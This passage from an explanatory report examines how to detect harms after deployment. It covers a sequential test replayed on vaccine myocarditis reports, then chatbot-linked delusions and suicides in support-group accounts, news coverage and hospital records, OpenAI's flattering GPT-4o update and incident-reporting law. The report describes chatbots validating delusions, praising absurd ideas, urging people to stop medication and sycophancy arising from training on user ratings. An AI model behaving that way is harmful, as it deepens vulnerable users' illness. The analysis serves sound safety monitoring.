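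Disproportionality analysis, which gave conflicting results for the weight-loss drugs, compares reports about one product with reports about others. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) instead compare groups of people who used the same product, and update the comparison with each new report. When they replayed American vaccine reports in order, they found that the method would have flagged young men about two months before US officials saw more cases of heart inflammation than they expected.

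### How uneven the risk was

By 11 June 2021, the United States had given about 296 million doses of mRNA vaccine, and the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of reports per million second doses for illness that began within a week of the dose. These counts include pericarditis, inflammation of the tissue around the heart.

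| Age | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 29 | 40.6 | 4.2 |
| 30 and over | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The rate was highest in boys aged 12 to 17, at 62.8 per million. An average over everyone looks much less worrying. The English study that noted the gap in the trials covered people aged 16 and over. It estimated one extra case per million after a first Pfizer dose, ten after a second Moderna dose, and about 40 after catching COVID-19.

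Most cases were mild, but of 323 confirmed patients under 30, 96% went to hospital. None of them had died by the time Gargano and colleagues wrote. FDA (2025) describes a later study in which heart scans often still showed signs of injury about five months after vaccination. Nobody knows yet what those signs mean for the patients' long-term health.

### Shares of reports and shares of users

Dai and colleagues' method begins by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. People aged 12 to 29 had received 18% of the mRNA doses by 11 June but accounted for 58% of the myocarditis reports that gave an age. Their share of reports was 3.3 times their share of doses.

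A ratio slightly above 1 could be due to chance, or to some people being quicker to report than others. The analyst therefore chooses a factor, β, and tests whether the ratio is greater than that. If β is 2, the test flags a group only when there is good evidence that its share of reports is more than double its share of users. (This also means it can never flag a group that makes up half of the users or more, because no group can send in more than 100% of the reports.)

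The analyst tests every combination of the recorded characteristics at once, such as women aged 40 to 49, so nobody has to suspect young men beforehand. But the characteristics have to be recorded both for the people in the reports and for users in general. If the vaccine had mainly harmed people with a particular gene, a test based on age and sex could not have identified them.

### A bet on every report

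An ordinary statistical test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the analyst looks at the data once, at a time chosen in advance. An analyst who checks again after each of 500 reports has 500 chances to be misled by a run of coincidences. Dai and colleagues try several ways to avoid this problem and favour one that works like a series of bets.

Suppose a gambler has $1 to bet on each group. Before each report arrives, he bets that it will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of reports were β times its share of users. If its share of reports is lower, he loses money on average. So if he becomes rich, the group's share of reports is probably more than β times its share of users.

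The test keeps track of w, the natural logarithm of the gambler's money, which starts at 0. After report number t, the update is

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + ln[1 + λₜ(xₜ − βu)]

where u is the group's share of users, and xₜ is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't. The size of the bet, λₜ, is between 0 and 1. A formula sets it before the report arrives, making it larger if bigger bets would have paid off so far.

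If a group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and λ is 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, he breaks even on average, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If it sends half of them, his money typically grows by about 12% per report.

The test flags the group when w reaches

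ln(N/α)

where N is the number of groups and α is the acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. Dai and colleagues used 29 groups and an α of 10%, so the threshold was ln(290), or 5.67. In other words, the gambler had to turn $1 into $290. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, someone betting at fair or unfavourable odds has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever doing that, however long he plays. For 29 groups, these chances add up to at most 10%. The analyst can therefore check after every report without causing extra false alarms. In its basic form, the guarantee assumes that each report is equally likely to come from the group whatever came before, which a burst of publicity could upset.

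Dividing α by the number of groups is the same correction that nearly doubled the required sample in the earlier example with 20 groups. Here, adding groups raises the threshold slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N. Going from 29 groups to 1,000 raises it from 5.67 to 9.21, so a flag would take roughly 60% more reports.

Small groups are a bigger problem. The table shows roughly how many reports the test needs if a group's share of reports is five times its share of users. The figures are for 29 groups, a β of 2 and a test that makes the largest allowed bet from the start. The real test has to learn how much to bet, so it would need somewhat more reports.

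| Group's share of users | Group's share of reports | Total reports before a flag | Reports from the group itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 31 | 16 |
| 1% | 5% | 380 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3,900 | 19 |

Fewer than 20 reports from the group are enough in each case, but a small group takes much longer to produce them. If the product receives ten relevant reports a week, the largest group here would take about three weeks to stand out, and the smallest would take more than seven years.

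### What a flag implies

A flag means that a group is over-represented among the reports, not necessarily that it is harmed more often. To relate the two, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. If 1,000 people are harmed and the database receives 200 reports, the ratio is 0.2. Some of the 200 reports may be mistaken, so the ratio is not quite the share of harms that people report.

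A group's share of reports divided by its share of users is equal to its reporting rate divided by everyone's reporting rate. Each reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio. Therefore

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / overall ratio)

If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the overall one, then a flag at β implies

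relative risk ≥ β/b

For example, if a group over-reports by at most 25% and the test flags it at 1.75, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so people in the group suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

In this section, relative risk compares one group of users with all users, whereas in the first section it compared users with non-users. A high relative risk here therefore doesn't show that the product caused the difference.

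We need a source other than the reports for the value of b, because with the reports alone we can't distinguish a group that suffers twice as much harm from one that is twice as likely to report it.

### Replaying the vaccine reports

For the replay, Dai and colleagues ran the VAERS reports about COVID-19 vaccines that mentioned myocarditis through the test in date order. The next table shows how many of these reports, from people of all ages, had arrived when the test raised each flag in 2021. For comparison, the table also includes a simpler test that flags a group when its running count of reports exceeds the number expected at β by a safety margin.

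| β | Betting test: men 18–29 | Betting test: males 12–17 | Counting test: men 18–29 | Counting test: males 12–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 (28 March) | 259 (11 May) | 74 (31 March) | 546 (1 June) |
| 3.0 | 80 (5 April) | 302 (15 May) | 111 (20 April) | 612 (6 June) |

Raising β from 2 to 3 delayed the betting test's first flag by only 19 reports, which suggests that young men's share of the reports was well over three times their share of vaccinations. Analysts can start with a low β and then try higher ones on the same data to see how large the disproportion is, without invalidating the test.

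The order of the reports also affected how quickly the betting test flagged a group. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times, the test flagged at least one group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles and took longer in the rest, so needing only 61 reports was fairly lucky.

The 12-to-17 group was flagged two days before vaccines were authorised for 12- to 15-year-olds, so nearly all the boys in those reports must have been 16 or 17.

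Dai and colleagues also had to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people. The government published vaccination figures by age and by sex, but not for the two combined, so they multiplied one share by the other. If 15% of vaccinated people were aged 18 to 29 and 48% were male, they would estimate that men aged 18 to 29 made up 7.2%. This assumes that the proportion of men was the same at every age. A modest error wouldn't have mattered for young men, who were so heavily overrepresented in the reports, but it could easily cause a group close to the threshold to be wrongly flagged or missed.

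### What officials saw that spring

The European Medicines Agency began reviewing cases in April 2021, according to *Disentangling a Thorny Issue*. Israel's health ministry recorded 136 definite or probable cases between December 2020 and May 2021.

In the United States, a group of vaccine safety experts met weekly to review the data. By 17 May they had noticed that the cases were mostly in adolescents and young adults, more often in males, and typically within four days of vaccination. But CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) for that day says rates of reported myocarditis "have not differed from expected baseline rates". A week later, the group had found more VAERS cases than expected among 16- to 24-year-olds after the second dose, but a separate monitoring system based on health records still showed no excess.

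Live Science's *COVID-19 vaccine benefits 'clearly' outweigh risks of rare myocarditis in teens* reports that on 23 June the group's chair, Grace Lee, told a public meeting that the data suggested a "likely association" in adolescents and young adults. Two days later, the FDA announced a warning in the vaccines' fact sheets, according to IHS's *Revised Fact Sheets* (2021). The betting test's first flag would have come 62 days before officials found an excess in VAERS and 94 days before the warning.

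This comparison makes the test look more useful than it would have been at the time, because Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis. In March 2021 an analyst would have had to choose it from a long list of possible side effects, or run the test on all of them with a higher threshold. Dai and colleagues suggest that case studies published in early 2021 could have led an analyst to choose myocarditis. That seems plausible, but then doctors would have discovered the problem first, and the test would only have identified who was affected.

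Officials also had to check whether the reports were accurate. By June, CDC doctors had reviewed 484 reports about people under 30 and confirmed 323 of them. *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24* describes a later count in which 1,626 of 1,991 reports met the definition of myocarditis.

Once the US government's vaccine advisers accepted that the risk existed, they weighed it against the vaccine's benefits separately for each group. They estimated 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis for every million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29, while those doses would prevent 560 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19 over 120 days. For older men, they estimated three or four cases, with 4,598 admissions and 700 deaths prevented. The advisers kept recommending the vaccine to everyone aged 12 and over, and asked for the warning to reach young males in particular.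 The estimates depended on infection rates in May 2021, so the balance could change as the pandemic did.

The warning is still more specific than most. Since 2025 the label has given a rate of about 8 cases per million doses for people up to 64, and about 27 per million for males aged 12 to 24. In December 2025, after CNN reported that the FDA was preparing a boxed warning, the agency's head said it had no plans to add one, according to Bloomberg's *FDA Chief Says No Plans to Put Boxed Warning on Covid Vaccines* (2025).

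### Young men get myocarditis more often anyway

Before the pandemic, myocarditis was already more common in males than females, and in adolescents and young adults than in older people. Even if the vaccines had not caused any myocarditis, some people would have developed it soon after vaccination, and a disproportionate number of them would have been young men. Dai and colleagues' test could have flagged young men for that reason alone.

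The invented example in the first section shows how serious this problem could be for chatbots. Vulnerable users were 1% of all users but had 34% of the crises, a ratio of 34. Without the product, they would still have had 17% of the crises, a ratio of 17. If people reported every crisis, a test with a β of 2 would flag the group whether or not the product did any harm.

One remedy is to replace the group's share of users with its share of the crises expected without the product. In the example, that share is 17%, so the ratio would be 1 for a harmless product and 2 for the harmful one. Dai and colleagues say that the same algorithms could use such baselines, but that analysts would need to work out again what a flag implied about the harm.

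Timing helped settle whether the cases after vaccination were coincidental. Of the confirmed patients under 30, 92% fell ill within a week of vaccination, whereas coincidental cases should be spread more evenly. The health-record system compared the week after a dose with a period three to six weeks after the second dose. Since everyone in the comparison was vaccinated, young men's higher background risk couldn't easily explain the difference. *Myocarditis or Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination* reports a later analysis of those records that found a substantially higher risk at ages 18 to 39, especially in the week after the second dose.

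Health records can also reveal a harm from very few cases. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied a different repeated test to national data after the fact. For people aged 18 to 39, the test reached the threshold after 11 cases for the first dose and 7 for the second.

### When groups report at different rates

Dai and colleagues also tested their method on mortgages, where they could check its results. They used records of 183,000 refused applications to three large US lenders and counted a refusal as a harm when the applicant's debts were low relative to income. They then simulated complaints under different assumptions about who would complain, and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

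The next table gives the betting test's average results with a β of 1.8. The last column is β/b, with b set to the largest over-reporting by any group.

| Who complains | Complaints before first flag | True relative risk of flagged group | Relative risk the flag guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with low debts | 16,425 | 1.98 | 1.3 |
| Everyone refused | 9,977 | 1.89 | 0.8 |
| Mostly people with high debts | 4,629 | 1.76 | 0.7 |

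When most complaints came from people whom the lender had good reason to refuse, the test raised an alarm sooner but flagged a less severely harmed group. The guaranteed relative risk was also only at least 0.7, which is compatible with no extra harm. The flagged groups were worse off in these simulations, but an analyst without the full records could not have known that.

Under-reporting can hide a group. If its members face five times the average risk but their report-to-incidence ratio is only 30% of the overall ratio, their share of reports will be 1.5 times their share of users. A test with a β of 2 would be very unlikely to flag them, however many reports came in. This could well happen with chatbots, because someone who believes a delusion has little reason to report it as a harm.

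### What a chatbot developer would need

A developer would need a steady supply of reports about a specific harm, with enough detail to assign each affected person to a group. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* identified no public system in mainstream use in 2025 that combined users' reports about an AI product in this way. The developer would also need a defensible value for b, a rough estimate of how common the harm is without the chatbot and, above all, the share of users in each group.

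The shares are easy to find for some groups. Dai and colleagues point out that a group could be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. Similarly, an AI developer can look up what share of its users talked to each version of a model or had a memory feature switched on. The developer would still have to choose between counting people and counting use. If minors are 10% of users but account for 20% of chat time and 20% of reports, they are over-represented per person but not per hour.

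Age is harder, because children can lie about it. Suppose 10% of users are minors, but six in ten of them registered as adults, so only 4% of accounts are listed as minors'. If parents give their children's real ages when they report a harm, and minors are at no greater risk than anyone else, 10% of the reports will concern minors. Their share of reports will then be 2.5 times their listed share of accounts, and the test will eventually flag minors by mistake.

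Using the registered age for both reports and users would remove this error, but the test would then cover only children who had given their true age. Those who lied would count as adults, and they may be at greater risk because they would also miss any protections the developer had for minors.

Users with a mental illness are even harder to count, because people don't normally enter a diagnosis when they sign up. Figures for the general population are a poor substitute. If 1% of the population has a history of psychosis but 3% of the chatbot's users do, perhaps because lonely people are drawn to it, using the 1% figure will make the ratio three times too high.

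The developer could instead try to identify these users from their messages. If 1% of users had a history of psychosis, and software recognised 80% of them while wrongly labelling 1% of everyone else, more than half of the people it labelled would have no such history. A long conversation about a delusion might also lead to a report and cause the software to label the user as psychotic, even if he had been well before it started. Labelled users would then be over-represented among the reports largely because the same conversations produced both the labels and the reports. To reduce this problem, the developer could label people using only messages from before a certain date and count only harms that began later, although it would have few earlier messages from new users.

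An anonymous survey may be a better option, because the test needs only the group's share of users, not a label for each account. The developer could ask a random sample of users whether they had ever had a psychotic episode, and ask everyone who sent in a report the same question. If 10,000 people answered and 1% said yes, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points, which is small enough to allow for by raising β. Nonresponse is a greater concern. If users with a history of psychosis were half as likely to answer as other users, the survey would underestimate their share by about half, which would roughly double their ratio.

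## Delusions and suicides linked to chatbots: what users and families report

Chatbots have no equivalent of VAERS or the Yellow Card scheme. The closest substitute so far is a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI has damaged their mental health or that of someone close to them. Between August 2025 and February 2026 the form received 237 responses, which Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London analysed in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*.

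Removing duplicates and responses with too little detail left 185 accounts. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and friends wrote the other 90. Raters with clinical experience found clear descriptions of delusions in 102. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones, which Morrin and colleagues suggest may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. About a fifth of all 185 accounts mentioned a hospital admission, and four described a death by suicide.

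The figure of 102 is less solid than it looks. Two raters judged each account separately, choosing between "present", "possibly mentioned", "not mentioned" and "explicitly absent", and on delusions they agreed only 71% of the time. They would have agreed about 39% of the time by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (0.71 − 0.39)/(1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.52

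A third rater settled the disagreements, but a different team could easily have arrived at 90 or 115.

Like the emails to Panorama about Seroxat, these accounts came from people who chose to complain. They can't show how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it. If 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had a first psychotic episode in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 90,000 people, many of whom would have been talking to a chatbot at the time. The 185 accounts could all be coincidences, or they could be a tiny fraction of the cases chatbots caused.

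Still, they meet the definition of a signal. Dozens of people described the same sequence, in which a chatbot agreed with a strange belief and the belief grew, and that is specific enough to investigate. Morrin and colleagues call their own findings preliminary signal detection. (Two of them have funding from OpenAI for other research, and another co-author heads the Human Line Project.)

### What users notice and what relatives notice

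The two kinds of account differ so much that their average is often misleading.

| | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 12.6% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Admitted to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |

Overall, 32.4% of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The form for relatives had no question about this, so the low figure in their column shows little about the people they described. The users' own figure of 54.7% is a better guide. The relatives' form did have direct questions about isolation and about whether the person thought the AI was conscious, which probably helps explain why relatives mentioned both so often.

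Other differences between users' and relatives' reports reflect what each could see. A user who reports being harmed by a chatbot has usually recovered some insight, meaning the ability to recognise a delusion as one. Relatives can report on people who haven't. But relatives rarely see the conversations, which may be why only one relative said that the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with 20 users.

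Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may write in about more severe cases. All four suicides were necessarily reported second-hand. But hospital admissions and involuntary admissions were each about equally common in first-hand and second-hand accounts, so the difference in severity may be smaller than the figures for delusions and isolation imply.

The gap in the number of minors is harder to explain. Twelve users under 18 wrote in about themselves, but only one second-hand account concerned a minor, even though the form had a question about minors. A third of the second-hand accounts came from partners or former partners, who would be writing about adults. Parents may also have been unaware of what their children were discussing with a chatbot. A reporting system that relied on parents would have missed nearly all of these children.

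The accounts also suggest that a record of psychosis would be a poor way to identify people at risk. Of the 95 users who wrote in, 46 described delusions but only 8 mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder. So at least 38 of the 46 had no known history that a developer could have used to protect them, even with access to their medical records.

### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

Only 86 accounts gave a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It also let the chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations. Either change could have made a delusion worse, but OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, so it can hardly account for harm that began over the following five months. Growth in the number of users could also explain some of the cases.

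The dates may partly reflect the timing of the form, which opened in August 2025. Accounts that gave a duration typically described four months of symptoms, and someone reporting four months of symptoms that August would have dated their start to April. Someone whose troubles began in December had barely two months to recognise the problem and find the form before the data ended. Publicity could also have contributed, since *Rolling Stone* and *The New York Times* ran prominent stories about chatbot delusions in May and June.

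Reports alone can't separate these explanations. A developer could partly separate them by comparing new cases per user before and after each change, or by comparing people who received the memory feature early with similar people who received it later.

### Newspapers and courts

News coverage gives a different picture of who is harmed than the Human Line accounts do. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analysed 71 articles about 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 (57%) of the 61 articles whose outcome could be coded, compared with 2% in the Human Line accounts. Of the 57 articles that gave an age, 21 were about minors, and 19 of those concerned a death.

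These are counts of articles, so a death that several newspapers covered is counted several times. The evidence in the articles was also limited. It consisted mainly of chat logs or screenshots in 34 of the 61, and came from police or medical documents in only one. More than half of the 71 articles contained no definite information about the person's psychiatric history, and only four mentioned that something other than the chatbot might explain what had happened.

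Databases that collect news stories have the same problems and can add their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents based on news coverage. One entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), is about a Danish study of medical records. The entry treats the study itself as an incident and states that chatbot use has "directly led" to worsening mental health and suicides, although the Danish researchers had said explicitly that they hadn't shown causation.

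Lawsuits strongly influence which cases become news. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues had information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A legal complaint gives a journalist named people, a sequence of events and often long extracts from the conversations. Lawsuits also skew coverage towards deaths, because a family is more likely to sue over a death than over a month of lost sleep.

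*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes the nonfatal case of an Ontario man who sued OpenAI. He had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis and began by using ChatGPT to help with his son's homework. Over three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, and he developed paranoia and insomnia.

Lawsuits can produce better evidence than a web form or a newspaper, because a court can order a company to hand over complete conversations and internal records, and the company's lawyers have every reason to look for other explanations. But this happens late, if at all. An initial complaint contains only one side's account, and if the parties settle, the records may never become public. Lawsuits are therefore more useful for establishing what happened to one person than for detecting a pattern.

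### What psychiatrists wrote down

Psychiatric records avoid some of these biases, because a clinician has examined the patient and nobody has to decide to complain. In the Danish study, the first large attempt to use such records, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they found mentions in the notes of 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six were suicidal or harming themselves, and five had eating disorders.

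If just one in ten of these patients used a chatbot, that would be 5,400 people, but the notes mention chatbots for only 126. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the study mostly measures how often the subject happened to come up. Østergaard calls the 38 cases the "tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He also thinks part of the increase over time came from staff becoming more aware of the technology, which is a clinical version of stimulated reporting.

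The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness. That is almost as many as the 38 who may have been harmed, but the ratio means little because staff have more reason to record problems than benefits.

In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published a larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. The Danish figure for delusions is similar, at 0.02%, while the Danish figure for harm of every kind is 0.07%. The figures from both studies are minimums, and they are not risks per chatbot user, because nobody knows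 how many of the patients used one.

Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. That was a much larger share than among psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly (3 of 17) or who had delusions about AI without any record of using a chatbot (8 of 28). Clinicians may ask more questions when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, which could explain the difference. But the finding fits the Human Line accounts, in which few of the users with delusions mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder.

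However, 24 of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient psychiatric treatment, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. A warning aimed at people with diagnosed psychosis would have come too late for most of them. Extending the warning to anyone who had ever had psychiatric treatment would have covered nearly all of them, but also a huge number of people at no particular risk.

The two sources seem to conflict on whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic. Of the Human Line accounts, 45% suggested a new mental illness and only 11% a worsening of an existing one. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 of their 28 cases, and that in 18 it had amplified symptoms already present or emerging. These findings can both be right, because a first episode often develops gradually and a family may notice it only when the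 person starts talking about a conscious machine. The raters of the Human Line accounts also agreed poorly on which illnesses were new (a kappa of 0.35).

The timing of the cases is also inconclusive. Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time of the flattering update. That later period made up about 57% of the study, so we would expect 16 cases in it if they were evenly spread. But the number of people using chatbots was growing quickly, and by 2025 clinicians had read about the problem and may have been more likely to record it.

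Detailed case reports come closer to the checks that drug assessors make. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with a dead relative. A chatbot had told her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital, but her symptoms later returned while she was using a chatbot again. Their return is weaker evidence than it would usually be in a drug investigation, because she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic medication, and her first episode came after she had used stimulants and gone two nights without sleep.

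Olisaeloka and colleagues point out that someone who is becoming unwell may also start using a chatbot more heavily, which may then make the illness worse. To find out whether the illness or the heavy use came first, researchers need the conversations and the medical history of the same person. A team at UCSF and Stanford plans to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

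| Source | What it counts | Age | Deaths by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Line Project | 185 accounts | Median 35 | 4 |
| News coverage | 71 articles about 36 cases | 21 of 57 articles concern minors | 35 of 61 articles |
| Danish records | 38 patients | Median 28 | Not reported |
| Vanderbilt records | 28 patients | Median 27.5 | Not reported |

A company that relied only on the news would conclude that its main problem was suicidal teenagers. It would conclude that the problem was delusions in adults if it read only the responses to the support group's form, and young people in the early stages of psychosis if it read only the hospital records. All three groups may be at risk, but the company would not have identified them all from any single source.

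### The update that everybody noticed

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, fully released by Friday 25 April 2025, is the best-known case in which complaints helped get a chatbot changed. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd ideas, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear by Sunday that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

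The fault came partly from training the model on users' ratings. OpenAI scores its models' answers on several measures and trains them to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the score that had been limiting flattery.

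Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, and released the update on the basis of the good results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

A person whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may well give the answer a thumbs-up. A trial that averages everyone's ratings would then count the harm as a success, and analyzing vulnerable users separately wouldn't help if it used the same ratings.

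It isn't certain how much the public complaints mattered, because OpenAI says it was also watching its own usage data and feedback that weekend. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, which Jessica Dai and colleagues revised in June 2026, argues that likes and reposts on Twitter crudely added reports together, showing that a great many people had the same complaint.

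Sycophancy was unusually well suited to mass complaint. It affected people whatever they used ChatGPT for, anyone could reproduce it in a minute, and the screenshots were funny. The paper contrasts it with some Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described partners and relatives developing "spiritual delusions" through ChatGPT. Many of those cases had begun weeks before the update. National publications covered them, but no comparably quick fix followed, surely in part because the problem was harder, with no single update to withdraw. Dai and colleagues also suspect that a collection of personal stories puts less pressure on a company than thousands of people making the same complaint.

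Rarity alone could hide a problem, as a hypothetical example shows. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Suppose one fault annoyed a tenth of them, and another fed a delusion in 1 in 100,000. If 1 in 1,000 of the people affected by each fault posted about it, the first would produce 50,000 posts. The second would affect 5,000 people but produce only five posts.

Harm that develops slowly is also difficult to show in a screenshot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes without any single message that looks unsafe. Compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people can develop the same way. A teenager who gradually stops seeing friends has no shocking chatbot reply to post, and may not think anything is wrong.

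Posts can still be useful when analysed together. Dai and colleagues describe a study of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in which posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to become much more common after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted the change almost as it happened, nearly a year before the flattering update. OpenAI would then have known what to look for, although the change wouldn't have shown that anyone was being harmed.

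### Deciding in advance when to act

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes a more deliberate version of what happened on Twitter. People who use an AI system, or are affected by it, report specific bad experiences. The scheme's operators combine the reports over time to look for patterns in the system's behavior. A pattern that meets a condition set in advance triggers a response, such as an investigation or a return to the previous model.

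Many existing reporting schemes focus on either resolving individual reports or finding patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns across these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted. Staff at the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for patterns but don't try to resolve each report.

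By this standard, the Human Line Project has a way to collect reports but little else. The King's College analysis combined the reports once, and it appeared about seven months after the last report arrived. No company had promised to act when the number of reports reached a set level.

For a chatbot, the condition could be the test from the vaccine replay. A developer might commit to having clinicians read the relevant conversations within a week if users of one model version sent in more than twice their share of the reports about delusions. If the clinicians confirmed the problem, the developer would withdraw that version. Setting the rule beforehand matters because a company with a launch planned will be tempted to explain away bad news, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts. A rule written for delusions won't detect a harm nobody has thought of, so somebody still has to read the reports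 that don't fit it.

Who runs the scheme also matters. A developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. An outside organisation can publish them, but it has little information beyond the reports and has to raise money every year. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching and found that people who didn't speak English were the worst affected, which is the kind of subgroup harm such schemes are meant to find. YouTube responded in public but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

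People can also misuse a public reporting form. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews. A few hundred coordinated complaints could easily outnumber reports from a small group, so a scheme would need some way to check reports, such as asking for a copy of the chatbot conversation.

Other proposals from 2026 are less detailed. Olisaeloka and colleagues want testing before release and reporting of adverse events for as long as a chatbot is in use. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time and relate any harm to model updates. The suggestion to extend Britain's Yellow Card scheme to AI has the advantage that the scheme already exists.

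### What companies have to report

The law already requires some reporting, but few of the rules were written with these harms in mind. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents. They must report these without undue delay to the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

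The Act counts a death or serious harm to someone's health as a serious incident if an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to it. A suicide could therefore qualify, but the company has to judge whether its product played a part, whereas a drug report requires only a suspicion. Article 55 also doesn't cover a small company that runs a companion app on someone else's model.

Articles 72 and 73 are closer to drug safety rules. Article 72 requires companies to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if the incident may have killed someone. But both articles cover only "high-risk" systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for those systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such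 as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The two articles will have little practical effect before then. Even afterwards, a chatbot that people use for company won't normally count as high-risk.

The same amendment put the AI Office in charge of supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should include ChatGPT, so one regulator could see incidents from several countries together. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission has published a template for reporting incidents with general-purpose models but has not yet published its final guidance on Article 73.

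California passed two relevant laws in 2025. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and members of the public can report them too. But the law is aimed at catastrophes, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people, and at models that escape their developers' control. Separate suicides by users after months of conversation would not normally count, even if there were a hundred of them.

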